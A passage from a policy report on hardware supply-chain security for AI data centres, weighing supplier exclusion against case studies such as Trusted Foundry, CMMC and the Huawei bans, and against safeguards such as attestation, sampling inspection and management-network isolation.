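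Removing small suppliers may also encourage more attempted attacks. Varian compares the attacker's ratio of cost to benefit with the defender's. The attacker gives up if the defender's ratio is lower, but if the attacker's is lower, the attacker persists and the defender has to make as much effort as it can. To an attacker who wants to disable the fleet, breaking into a supplier that provides all the equipment could be worth five times as much as breaking into one that provides a fifth. The attacker's ratio would then fall to a fifth of its former level, which might make a previously unattractive attack worthwhile.

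How many attackers would move to another supplier depends on what they want. A spy targeting a particular AI developer will look for another way in. A ransomware gang that breaks into any company with a weak password may never learn that a small supplier has lost a customer, so it has no reason to follow that customer to the new supplier. Removing small suppliers therefore works better against opportunistic criminals than against determined spies, who are probably more likely to tamper with hardware.

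If a buyer drops its small suppliers, some attacks would move to other buyers instead of to the remaining supplier. That makes the buyer safer but leaves the industry little better off. The rejected suppliers may also lose the income they need to improve their security, while still selling to everyone else.

### The same small firms one tier down

A buyer that drops a small supplier may still have that firm's products in its servers, because large server makers buy many parts from smaller companies, possibly including the one the buyer dropped.

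In the last row of the table, the large supplier gets its parts from the same five small firms and passes them on unchecked. The buyer still faces the small firms' risks, plus the large supplier's own 1 percent risk. All three measures are worse than if the buyer bought from the five firms directly. For example, the chance of any compromise rises from 18.5 to 19.3 percent.

The large supplier can make up for this by inspecting what it buys. If it catches half of the compromised deliveries, the chance of any compromise falls to 10.5 percent and the expected share to 3 percent. It has to catch about a quarter to match the expected share from buying directly. In this case, the buyer is safer because of the supplier's inspections. These may well be better than the buyer's own, particularly if the buyer is a small cloud company and the supplier is the size of Dell. However, the buyer has also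 given up its direct contracts with the five firms, which may make it harder to see their security records or demand improvements.

### Fewer suppliers in a deep chain

Having fewer suppliers can also make deliveries less reliable, and the effect can build up from tier to tier. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, modelled networks in which each firm needs several specialised inputs and can get each one from a few possible suppliers. If a firm needs *m* inputs and has *n* suppliers for each, the chance that it can produce is

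(1 − (1 − *x* × *r*)ⁿ)ᵐ,

where *r* is the chance that a supplier can produce and *x* is the chance that its relationship with the firm works. A lost shipment or a misunderstood order can make the relationship fail. The expression inside the outer brackets is the chance that at least one supplier delivers a particular input, and the power *m* is there because the firm needs all its inputs. The answer for one tier becomes *r* for the next.

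Suppose every firm needs two inputs and each supplier relationship works 80 percent of the time. The firm at the end of a five-tier chain can produce 98 percent of the time if every firm has three suppliers for each input, but only 74 percent of the time if every firm has two. The drop is this large because the losses from having one fewer supplier per input accumulate over the five tiers.

In an extremely deep chain, the decline becomes a sudden collapse. If each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each, about 79 percent of firms can produce when supply relationships work slightly more than 84 percent of the time, but almost none can when they work slightly less often than that. With three suppliers for each input, the collapse doesn't happen until reliability falls to about 65 percent. A small general shock, such as a credit shortage that makes every relationship slightly less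 reliable, can cause this collapse even in a network that copes easily with individual failures.

Real suppliers are usually much more reliable than this. If relationships work 95 percent of the time, a five-tier chain with two suppliers for each input still produces more than 99 percent of the time, so a third supplier adds little. But Elliott and colleagues show that, under a range of conditions, firms spend so little on their relationships that a small drop in reliability could make production collapse across the whole network. Each firm pays for its own precautions, while many of the benefits go to its customers and their customers. A planner who took account of everyone's losses would always spend enough to avoid this fragility.

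If the supply of one product is fragile, every product that depends on it is at risk too, however many tiers away. A server maker with three sources of finished circuit boards could still have to stop production if all three depend on a fragile supply of glass cloth. Removing small firms from tier 1 doesn't fix such a weakness, and may make it worse if the buyer's larger suppliers follow the same policy and leave some tier 4 input with a single source.

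### The data that would replace the invented numbers

The main input the model needs is the yearly chance that a supplier delivers compromised equipment, broken down by supplier size and product type. General breach records can't provide this, but buyers could estimate it by pooling their hardware inspection results, including the number of suppliers they checked and found nothing wrong with.

A buyer would need data on many suppliers to tell whether one type is riskier than another. If suppliers of one type had a 4 percent chance of being compromised in a year and those of another had a 1 percent chance, 100 suppliers of each type would produce about four compromises and one, a gap that could easily be due to luck. With 1,000 of each, the expected numbers would be 40 and 10. A buyer that checks 300 suppliers for a year and finds no compromise can be 95 percent confident only that the average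 chance is below about 1 percent, and only if its checks would have caught every case.

To judge how independent its suppliers are, a buyer needs to know which firmware, factories and subcontractors they share. Bills of materials that go down several tiers would reveal many of these links. The Air Force workshop found no sound way to measure how diverse a set of computers was, and counting hardware brands isn't one either. A better measure would be the largest share of the fleet that a single flaw or stolen signing key could affect.

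Displacement is the hardest assumption to replace with data. Researchers could compare attacks on the remaining suppliers before and after a large buyer cut its list, using similar suppliers to other buyers as a control group. They would need records of both failed and successful attacks, which companies rarely share. Even then, past attacks might be a poor guide to future ones. The Air Force workshop warned that a government is unlikely to use its subtlest methods while simpler ones still work, so a buyer that blocks the simpler methods may face attacks that its data doesn't include.

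## What happened when buyers narrowed their list of suppliers

Governments have already restricted which suppliers they, their contractors or their telephone companies may buy from, and the results are a partial check on the exclusion model, which uses invented numbers. The US Trusted Foundry programme selects chip makers whose sites and staff officials have cleared to handle secrets. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) selects American defence suppliers by their certified security practices. The bans on Huawei's telephone equipment and the warnings about Chinese-made power transformers are based on country. None of these measures excludes firms for being small, although CMMC burdens small firms most.

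### The Trusted Foundry programme

The US Department of Defense set up the Trusted Foundry programme with the NSA in 2004. Chip production was moving to Asia, and officials feared that foreign factories could add malicious code or leak military designs. The department therefore used accredited suppliers for certain chips in critical systems. Its accreditation process included security clearances.

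By August 2014 the programme had 64 trusted suppliers, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Only IBM offered leading-edge technology, so the programme had a single source for it despite the long list. Fifteen of the other 63 could manufacture chips, but only older kinds, and industry officials told the GAO that customers hardly used them.

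Mak found that the department's strategy covered integrity and confidentiality but did not address the risk of relying on one supplier. In 2005, an advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, had urged the department to plan its chip supply before problems with individual sources became emergencies. In October 2014, IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by an Abu Dhabi government fund, and it completed the transfer in July 2015. The department had avoided foreign manufacturers for a decade, but its only trusted source of leading-edge chips was now foreign-owned, and the auditors found no near-term alternative.

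GlobalFoundries kept the plants running, so the supply of chips continued. But in 2018 it shelved its next generation of technology, 7 nanometres (smaller numbers mean newer generations). That left 14 nanometres as the most advanced generation that secure American plants could make, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis In DoD's Trusted Foundry Program?* That October, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* warned that the department was "at very high risk" of soon losing the supplier altogether and had no plan for that.

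The warning was too pessimistic. In 2023 GlobalFoundries won a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, the third in a row for its trusted foundry business, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. But the department did lose access to newer technology. TSMC makes NVIDIA's current AI chips with processes several generations beyond 14 nanometres, so a buyer who insisted on GlobalFoundries' trusted plants could not get them.

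The department has since tried to rely less on the choice of factory. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) described projects meant to let any foundry make classified chips, which aimed to use several leading-edge plants by 2019. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that the department's chip agency later asked IBM, which no longer owned the plants, to run an "evidence based trusted enclave" inside a commercial factory. In such an enclave, the contractor controls access and surveillance and documents how the chips were made.

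This approach also costs money and hasn't ended reliance on single suppliers. GovCon Wire's *DMEA Eyes Trusted Foundry Access III Security Task Order Award to IBM* (2023) reports that the agency planned to give IBM the security work without competition, for up to $576 million through fiscal year 2033. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to expand secure production of leading-edge chips in the United States, which may eventually provide another source.

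The programme's defenders can point out that the department's needs don't suit commercial factories. It orders small numbers of unusual chips and needs them for decades, while commercial factories want large orders and soon abandon old technology. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies argues that the programme gives the department guaranteed access as well as integrity and confidentiality, and that it covers design, packaging and testing as well as manufacture. There is no public count of altered chips that the programme kept out, and no public comparison of its chips with those from ordinary plants. Trojans are so hard to find that even a count of zero would prove little.

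### Certification for defence suppliers

Since 2017, American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information have had to meet 110 security requirements, from staff training to two-factor authentication. For years the Defense Department relied mostly on the contractors' own word that they complied. When its inspector general checked ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were violating the requirements, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

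CMMC was the department's answer. The final rule, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), sets three levels:

| Level | Information the supplier handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The supplier or an outside assessor, every three years |
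| 3 | The same, for high-priority programmes | 134 | An outside assessor, then the government, every three years |

A supplier without the required CMMC level can't win the contract. The rule also includes a flow-down, a contract term that makes suppliers impose the buyer's security terms on their own suppliers, at every tier that handles the information. It therefore reaches the small firms deep in the chain that buyers usually can't see. However, CMMC mainly protects confidentiality, so an assessor checks whether a circuit-board maker guards its drawings but doesn't check whether anyone has altered its boards.

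In the proposed rule, the department estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small firm nearly $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000, according to DefenseScoop. The small firm would therefore spend a much larger share of its revenue. Averaged over the three years, the assessment would cost a company with $4 million in annual sales about $35,000 a year, or almost 0.9 percent of revenue, while a company with $400 million in sales would spend about $39,000 a year, or about 0.01 percent.

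The Small Business Administration, the federal agency that represents small firms, puts the total much higher, at up to about $593,800 per certification with an outside assessor and about $388,600 for a firm that may assess itself (SBA 2026). Spread over three years, $593,800 would be nearly 5 percent of the smaller company's revenue.

The estimates differ mainly because they count different things. The department assumed that suppliers already met the 110 requirements, as their contracts required, and counted only the cost of proving it. CSIS explains that new systems, encryption and security staff can cost more than the assessment. Much of the gap is therefore the cost of following a rule that had been in force for years, and it is unfair to blame all of it on certification. But a firm that had never complied still has to pay that cost, and a newcomer has to pay it before winning its first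 contract.

Self-assessment under CMMC began on 10 November 2025, with outside assessments due a year later and full application in November 2028. In December 2025 there were only 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Infonaligy, which sells compliance services, reports that about 76,600 organisations needed Level 2 certification. To assess them all every three years, each of the 92 assessment organisations would have had to complete about 278 assessments a year, or more than one per working day.

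On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the outside-assessment phase four months before it was due to start. Self-assessments and some government spot-checks continue. A task force received more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). But the suspension had already removed the deadline that would have shown how many firms could qualify.

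The SBA says that the pressure caused "many firms to leave or consider leaving" defence work, but it doesn't say how many or separate the firms that left from those that only considered it. The GAO report treats departures as a possibility the department should plan for. The number of small firms affected is also unclear. *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality*, from the accounting firm BDO, cites an estimate of 229,818 by the fourth year, which is more than the roughly 200,000 defence suppliers of all sizes that GAO counts. The SBA's figure is more than 120,000.

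Infonaligy counted about 1,042 certified firms in early 2026, or 1.4 percent of those that needed Level 2. Outside assessment was not yet compulsory, and the department had always expected most certifications in the third and fourth years, so the figure doesn't show that the remaining firms had failed. It does suggest that many suppliers would have missed the November deadline, because they were unprepared or couldn't get an assessor.

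Some of the burden came from large contractors. The department expected most small firms to need only Level 1, but prime contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work didn't involve the sensitive information. CSIS compares the demand to insurance, because a prime contractor can't be sure it will never need to share such information with them.

CMMC's defenders argue that stolen weapons data does the same damage regardless of the size of the firm that lost it, and that the inspector general's findings show self-reporting is unreliable. CSIS would keep the checks and help small firms pay for them with ten-year loans or grants, as Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already do. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has a stake in the programme, accepts that it should cut duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations.

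Nobody has published a comparison of breaches at certified and uncertified suppliers. About a thousand firms are certified, most of them only recently, so it is too early for a useful comparison. Better-prepared firms also probably certified first, so a lower breach rate among certified firms would not show that certification caused it.

### Removing Huawei from telephone networks

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone equipment, has around 200,000 staff. In January 2020 the British government barred it from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35 percent. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

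Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible, told Parliament that the decisions would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. In October 2022 the government gave operators 11 more months, until the end of 2023, to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks, which directs calls and data. The longer deadline for the rest of their networks lets operators replace much of the equipment when it would have worn out anyway.

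The United States had fewer Huawei customers, mostly small rural carriers that had bought its equipment because it was cheap. A March 2020 law set up a fund to help them replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the Federal Communications Commission put the eligible costs at $4.98 billion, so it could initially pay carriers only about 40% of those costs. The commission's chair warned that some might have to withdraw from the programme or shut down parts of their networks. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than four years after it had passed the law, and the small carriers, as buyers, bore the delay and uncertainty.

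Removing Huawei left British mobile operators with two main suppliers, Nokia and Ericsson. An outage in December 2018 had already shown the danger of relying on so few. An expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data on the British operator O2 for most of a day, and about 32 million people in Britain lost service. The fault also hit SoftBank in Japan. The British government treated dependence on two vendors as a security problem in itself, and in November 2020 it announced £250 million to help bring in others. In the terms of the exclusion model, the government had accepted a higher chance of losing half the network to reduce its exposure to one suspect supplier.

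Defenders of the bans argue mainly that the Chinese government could give Huawei orders. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and a supplier that updates a network's software could do great harm years after passing an inspection. Britain also had a more specific reason in July 2020, when new American sanctions threatened Huawei's access to chips. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for equipment built with unfamiliar replacements.

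Britain had unusually good evidence about Huawei's equipment because a dedicated centre had inspected the company's code since 2010. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering, but the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. No public study has examined the replacement equipment from Nokia and Ericsson in the same way, so it is impossible to tell how much better it is.

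The bans did not keep Chinese intelligence out of American telecom networks. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other large carriers, none of which had built its core network on Huawei equipment. According to government advisories, the group exploited known flaws in products from other makers, including Cisco. The bans may still have closed an easier route into the networks.

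### Chinese-made transformers in AI data centres

A data centre needs transformers to convert the grid's high voltage to a level its equipment can use. Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI, whose warning about hidden electronics rests on a single news story, would like as many transformers as possible to be made in the United States. They write that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. They also expect China to delay deliveries if it sees the United States approaching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

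So far, excluding suppliers has mostly been advised rather than required. In May 2020, President Trump signed an order that let the government block equipment from hostile countries in the main power grid. The order was not written for data centres, and the Biden administration suspended it in January 2021. The response to Gladstone's advice therefore shows what happens when a buyer can ignore an exclusion.

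Elon Musk's company xAI bought Chinese transformers for Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Oligarch Watch's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* found at least eight shipments in customs data, beginning in October 2024 and weighing 2,218 tonnes in total. xAI also bought transformers from Hyosung Hico, a South Korean company. When asked for comment, xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies", according to The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate*.

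The customs records are good evidence that the transformers came from China. They are no evidence that anyone tampered with them, and the public case for back doors in Chinese transformers in general is thin:

- In 2019, American authorities seized a Chinese transformer on its way to a Colorado substation. Their reasons remain classified, and they have published no findings.
- In 2021, the US National Intelligence Council judged that China's lead in advanced grid equipment "creates cyber vulnerability risks". That describes an opportunity, not a discovery.
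- In May 2025, Reuters reported that unexplained communication devices had turned up in Chinese solar inverters and batteries, which are different products.

A transformer is mostly an iron core and copper windings in a tank of oil, none of which can be hacked. A remote attacker would need electronics to target, such as the controls that adjust the voltage or the sensors that monitor the oil. A buyer could inspect or replace those parts without rejecting the whole transformer, although an inspection might miss a well-hidden device. The shipping records that Oligarch Watch cites do not show what electronics xAI's transformers contained.

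Supply from China is a stronger reason for concern. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) raises the possibility that suppliers in hostile countries could cut off American access to critical goods. They could do this without using a hidden device. A cutoff would do the most harm when a transformer fails and the operator has no spare.

The same shortage explains why xAI bought from China. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that many data-centre parts are on back order for years. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie put the wait for large transformers at 80 to 210 weeks in 2024. xAI says it built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, or about 17 weeks. If it had needed to order transformers with an 80-week wait, the building would have stood idle for more than a year. Harris and Harris concede that moving production to the United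 States or its allies would take years, so a strict ban now would delay data centres long before it produced alternatives.

They defend this by arguing that a government would have reason to prioritise attacking a national project to build superintelligence, and that screening parts can't stop an attacker who controls much of the supply chain. The details that might support this are blacked out in the published report. Security standards for AI data centres could be less strict than a total ban but stricter than letting companies buy whatever arrives first, as xAI was free to do.

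### What applies to a rule against small suppliers

| Case | Selects by | Who lost business | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Foundry | Trust | Chip makers without accreditation | Leading-edge supply from one company; no access to newer technology |
| CMMC | Certified practice | Some small firms, number unknown | About $105,000 to $594,000 per small firm for outside certification |
| Huawei removals | Country | Huawei, and ZTE in the United States | Up to £2 billion and two to three years in Britain; $4.98 billion in the United States |
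| Chinese transformers | Country | Nobody at Colossus | A possible wait of 80 weeks or more for a large unit |

None of these cases has a published measurement of security before and after the buyer narrowed its list, so they can't show whether a rule against small suppliers would make a buyer safer. They provide better evidence about costs.

The problem most likely to recur is dependence on the remaining suppliers. Its severity depends on how many approved firms can deliver the part, and the total number approved can be misleading, as the Trusted Foundry list of 64 shows. A buyer could probably exclude small makers of sheet metal and still have plenty of sellers, but excluding ASPEED for its small headcount would leave few.

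Removing a supplier's equipment costs less when buyers can wait until it is due for replacement. Britain's 2027 deadline allowed for this, but American carriers had to tear out equipment that still worked. AI developers replace their servers every few years, so they could phase out a supplier more cheaply than a rural telephone company could. Large cloud companies have more influence over chip makers than the Pentagon had. They place big enough orders to persuade a new supplier to enter the market, though its entry would still take time.

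A buyer has reason to treat Chinese suppliers as a common-cause risk because the Chinese government could give orders to many of them at once. This reasoning does not apply to small suppliers as a group, since no single authority could give orders to all the small firms in Ohio, Bavaria and Taiwan.

Trust and certification requirements transfer better than a size limit because they concern what a supplier does, and a small firm can meet them. Under a size limit, a 60-person company could fix every weakness an assessor found and still lose the contract, so it would have no reason to pay for the fixes.

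## Checks and safeguards that do not depend on the supplier's size

A buyer that judges suppliers by what they do rather than by headcount still has to decide what to check. NVIDIA's current rack contains about a million parts, and no buyer can X-ray them all or audit everyone who made them. Buyers can start by ranking the parts by how much harm each could cause.

### Ranking parts by potential harm

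The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this ranking criticality analysis, and has published a method to help organisations decide which assets to secure first (NIST, 2018). *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-161; Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), NIST's main guide to supply-chain security, uses the results to choose which parts to inspect, protect against tampering and scan for counterfeits. A supplier ranks higher if important systems use its products and if the buyer depends on it heavily.

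For an AI server, a buyer can judge the harm each supplier could cause by asking which secrets it holds, what its part could do to the rest of the machine, how many machines contain that part, and how long production would stop without it. A baseboard management controller (BMC) ranks high because it controls the whole server, and glass cloth ranks high because a replacement takes years. A steel bracket ranks low unless its maker has the drawings of an unreleased rack.

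The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with the NSA and agencies from six other countries, advises buyers to prioritize components and vendors responsible for critical security functions. A 20-person firm that writes the code for checking firmware signatures would therefore get more attention than a large maker of fans.

Ranking mostly takes staff time. Its main weakness is that a buyer can't rank a part it doesn't know about. The supplier inventory that Boyens and colleagues describe only has to cover tier 1 suppliers, so a buyer that stops there may never learn who wrote the firmware in its servers. The ranking can also lead to a design change. Boyens and colleagues recommend limiting the number, size and privileges of critical elements, and a BMC that can't read the server's main memory, for example, needs less checking than one that can.

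### Flow-down

A buyer usually has no contract with firms beyond tier 1, so it has to set requirements for them through flow-down terms, which each supplier must pass on to its own suppliers. Boyens and colleagues also recommend that buyers research a supplier's own suppliers before signing, including fourth and fifth parties, which roughly correspond to tiers 2 and 3. Suppliers of critical products should at least agree with their own suppliers to report problems.

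Flow-down works best against neglect. It can oblige a workshop to update its remote-access device or report a break-in it would otherwise hide. It does little against a firm that signs the terms and ignores them, as the ten contractors that the Pentagon's inspector general checked had done. It does nothing against a supplier that means harm.

Compliance also tends to weaken further down the supply chain. Suppose only 80 percent of firms at each tier pass the terms on and check that the next firm follows them. After four handovers, the terms would still be enforced in 41 percent (0.8⁴) of chains. They probably don't reach a glass weaver five or six tiers away.

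These terms create legal work for the buyer and security work for the suppliers, and the security work is hardest on small firms, as happened under CMMC. A buyer can reduce this work by matching the terms to the part's rank. It can also share fewer secrets. For example, a cable maker needs the position of two connectors but doesn't need the drawing of the whole server. Boyens and colleagues point out that sharing too much with suppliers raises the risk, while sharing too little makes them less efficient.

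### Root of trust and attestation

A contract gives the buyer a promise, while attestation gives it evidence from the device itself. This requires a root of trust, a protected component that checks the first code a device runs and anchors every later check. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded an open design for one, Caliptra, in 2022. The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes a block of circuitry that chip makers can build into processors, AI chips, storage drives and BMCs. In simplified form, it works like this:

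1. During manufacture, each chip receives its own secret random number. The manufacturer certifies an identity key that the chip derives from this secret.
2. When the chip starts, the root of trust checks the firmware's signature and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit.
3. The root of trust combines the secret with the fingerprint to produce a signing key. Altered firmware has a different fingerprint, so it can't obtain the key that belongs to the genuine version.
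4. The buyer's computer sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it together with the fingerprint, and the buyer compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones.

Attestation detects firmware that someone changed in a warehouse, outdated firmware with a known flaw, and counterfeit chips without a valid identity. The check is automatic, so a buyer can run it on every server every time it starts.

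A signature check misses an alteration made before the supplier signs a release, as happened with ASUS's update program in 2018. Caliptra can require the owner's signature on updates as well as the manufacturer's, so a thief who has stolen only the manufacturer's key can't install anything. This doesn't help if the owner signs every release without examining it. AMI's BMC firmware would also have passed the check despite its serious flaw, because the firmware was genuine. Start-up checks also don't reveal changes that an attacker later makes to a model in memory.

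The fingerprint also does not cover the chip's own circuits. The CHIPS Alliance specification excludes how the factory integrates the design, how firms test chips after manufacture, attacks that open the chip's package, and the security of the process that gives each chip its secret. Caliptra scrambles the stored secret to make theft harder, but somebody who obtained a chip's keys could impersonate it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts the private key from a chip that reports its location can fake the report.

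Caliptra's circuitry takes up very little of an AI chip. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, gives its size as 1,640,145 logic gates. At about four transistors per gate, that is 6.6 million transistors, or 0.003 percent of a chip with 200 billion, not counting Caliptra's memory. Running it is the larger burden. The buyer has to update its list of approved fingerprints with every release and keep staff to investigate each failure, because attestation gives no protection if false alarms lead staff to ignore real ones.

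Caliptra's developers publish the code and test results so that outsiders can check them. Microsoft also paid for an outside assessment of an early version, described in NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023). Bryankel argues that one consistent design lets the industry concentrate on strengthening it. This is also the argument for uniform software, and it has the same drawback, because one flaw in Caliptra could affect chips from many manufacturers at once.

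### Physical inspection

Inspection can find hardware changes that attestation misses. Boyens and colleagues recommend inspecting critical equipment before use and periodically afterwards. The chance of finding an altered unit depends on how many units the buyer examines and how many an attacker has altered.

Suppose a share *p* of a very large shipment is altered and the buyer inspects *n* units at random. The chance that every inspected unit is clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered unit, the buyer must bring this down to 5 percent, so

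n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If 1 percent of the units are altered, the buyer needs 299 random samples for a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one altered unit (ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1). If inspectors recognise only half of the altered units they examine, each sample has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing one, and the buyer needs 598.

The formula doesn't fit a shipment of 10,000 that contains exactly one altered unit. The chance that a sample of *n* units includes that unit is *n* divided by 10,000, so the buyer has to inspect 9,500 units for a 95 percent chance of finding it. A sample of 299 would find it only about 3 percent of the time.

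| Altered units | Inspectors recognise | Samples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of a very large shipment | All | 299 |
| 1% of a very large shipment | Half | 598 |
| One in a shipment of 10,000 | All | 9,500 |
| One in a shipment of 10,000 | Half | Out of reach, since one inspection of every unit gives only 50% |

The rows for imperfect inspection assume that inspectors have an independent chance of recognising each altered unit. If X-rays can't reveal a trojan, X-raying more units doesn't help.

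Inspecting a sample of units works well for finding widespread problems, such as relabelled drives or an extra component on every hundredth board. It also discourages an attacker from altering many units, because one discovery may lead the buyer to check the rest. But it is a poor defence against a targeted attack, such as the NSA's interception of equipment on its way to chosen customers.

A buyer can make targeting harder by hiding which units will be used for sensitive work. Boyens and colleagues suggest concealing where components are going and what they are for, and switching at random between delivery companies and routes. Suppose an operator receives 10,000 identical servers and then picks 100 at random to run its most sensitive models. An attacker who altered one server would have a 1 percent chance of reaching that group, and would have to alter about 294 to have a 95 percent chance.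 A random inspection of 299 servers would then have about a 99 percent chance of detecting at least one altered server, even if inspectors recognised only half of the altered units.

This doesn't help if the attacker can reach the servers after the operator has picked them. It also fails if all 10,000 do equally sensitive work, since any altered server is then useful to the attacker.

Inspecting most of a large order can be affordable. If one inspection cost $1,000, checking 9,500 servers in an order of 10,000 would cost $9.5 million, about 0.3 percent of the order's price at $280,000 per server. But stripping chips to look for trojans destroys them, so a buyer can do this to only a few. It makes sense to run cheap tests on every server, X-ray a random sample, and most closely inspect any server with a broken seal or an unexplained delay.

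### Isolating the management network

If a bad BMC gets past these checks, isolation can limit what it does. Boyens and colleagues recommend monitored boundaries between the buyer's systems and those of suppliers. For BMCs, an operator can build a separate management network with no route to the internet and let administrators in only through one guarded gateway. The operator should also block BMCs from contacting one another, so that one compromised server can't infect others.

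Isolating the BMC makes the AMI flaw much harder to exploit over a network, because an attacker has to reach the BMC first. It also cuts off an implant that needs to contact its maker, as the NSA's beacons did. Isolation doesn't stop malicious code that disables a server on a preset date, or an attack from the server's own main processor, which ASPEED's 2019 weakness made possible. An intruder who steals an administrator's account may also get through the gateway.

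The operator pays for extra switches and cables, and repairs take longer because a supplier's technicians can no longer log in directly. In return, the network limits the damage from an undiscovered BMC flaw, whichever company made the chip or wrote the firmware.

### Second sources and stocks

These measures do not keep a factory running when a part stops arriving. Boyens and colleagues advise buyers to plan for spare parts and alternative suppliers in advance, to diversify the supply of critical products, and to look for single points of failure at lower tiers. They say diversity also helps security, because a buyer with an alternative can switch more quickly if one product is compromised, and because a vulnerable component affects only the machines that use it.

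Assemblers can guard against supply interruptions by stockpiling cheap parts. Suppose an assembler builds 20 servers a day, each worth $280,000 and containing $280 of power connectors. A 180-day supply of connectors costs about $1 million, while a one-day stoppage delays $5.6 million worth of servers. High-bandwidth memory is far too expensive and scarce to stockpile this way. Stockpiling also doesn't protect secrets, and if someone altered the connectors before delivery, the assembler's six-month stock would be compromised.

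A second source can cover a longer outage, but the buyer has to test its product and give it regular orders, and a thief could steal the drawings from one more firm. A second source adds little if both firms use the same factory or firmware, so the buyer should ask both to name their subcontractors before paying to approve the second.

### Help for small suppliers

If a small supplier of an important part has weak security, the buyer can help improve that security. Security guides contain little about this option, but Boyens and colleagues suggest shared services for threat hunting (the search for intruders that automatic tools have missed) when an organisation can't afford its own.

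Sharing a security monitoring service reduces the fixed cost that puts small firms at a disadvantage. Round-the-clock monitoring requires five analysts, who at $150,000 each cost $750,000 a year, which a 60-person firm could hardly afford. Split between 20 such firms, the cost is $37,500 each, and a large customer could pay it for them. The analysts might catch a stolen password or ransomware before it stops deliveries, but would probably miss an employee who quietly alters a product. An intruder who takes over the service may also be able to enter all 20 firms, so its analysts should have no access to source code or signing keys.

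According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), anyone can build Caliptra into a chip, so a small chip designer can adopt a root of trust without designing its own.

Language models may reduce the manual work in design reviews. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) explains that reviews before manufacture still take a great deal of manual work, and that flaws they miss can remain undetected once the hardware is in use. The researchers ran an automated workflow on one module of an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission, and passed 30 of them on to other parts of the chip. Whether this is dangerous depends on the protections around the module. The result shows that such tools can find a missing check, but a deliberately hidden trojan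 is much harder to find.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to combine such safeguards for AI. A non-profit task force released it as draft 0.1 in March 2026. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest level in a 2024 report on protecting AI models by the research organisation RAND. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, though the draft doesn't necessarily represent their views.

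The threat model is a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. The operation has the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, several years to carry out the attack, and a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could target a supplier of any size, or buy one.

Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to apply NIST SP 800-161 to most of the supply chain. They want a diverse supply base for critical components "where feasible", and other protections where there are too few suppliers. That exception covers many of the most important inputs, including advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. They also want security requirements passed down through the whole chain, and research into fourth- and fifth-party suppliers.

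Developers would test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. To pass, a chip would have to prevent the server's main processor from reading its protected memory, produce valid attestation proofs, and reject unsigned firmware. Testing a sample is enough to find a feature that fails across an entire product line. It would probably miss one altered chip in 10,000, because that chip is unlikely to be in the sample, and an altered chip might pass all three tests even if it were included. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. They want chip makers to use anti-tamper methods from design onwards, but a buyer will find it hard to verify that they have done so.

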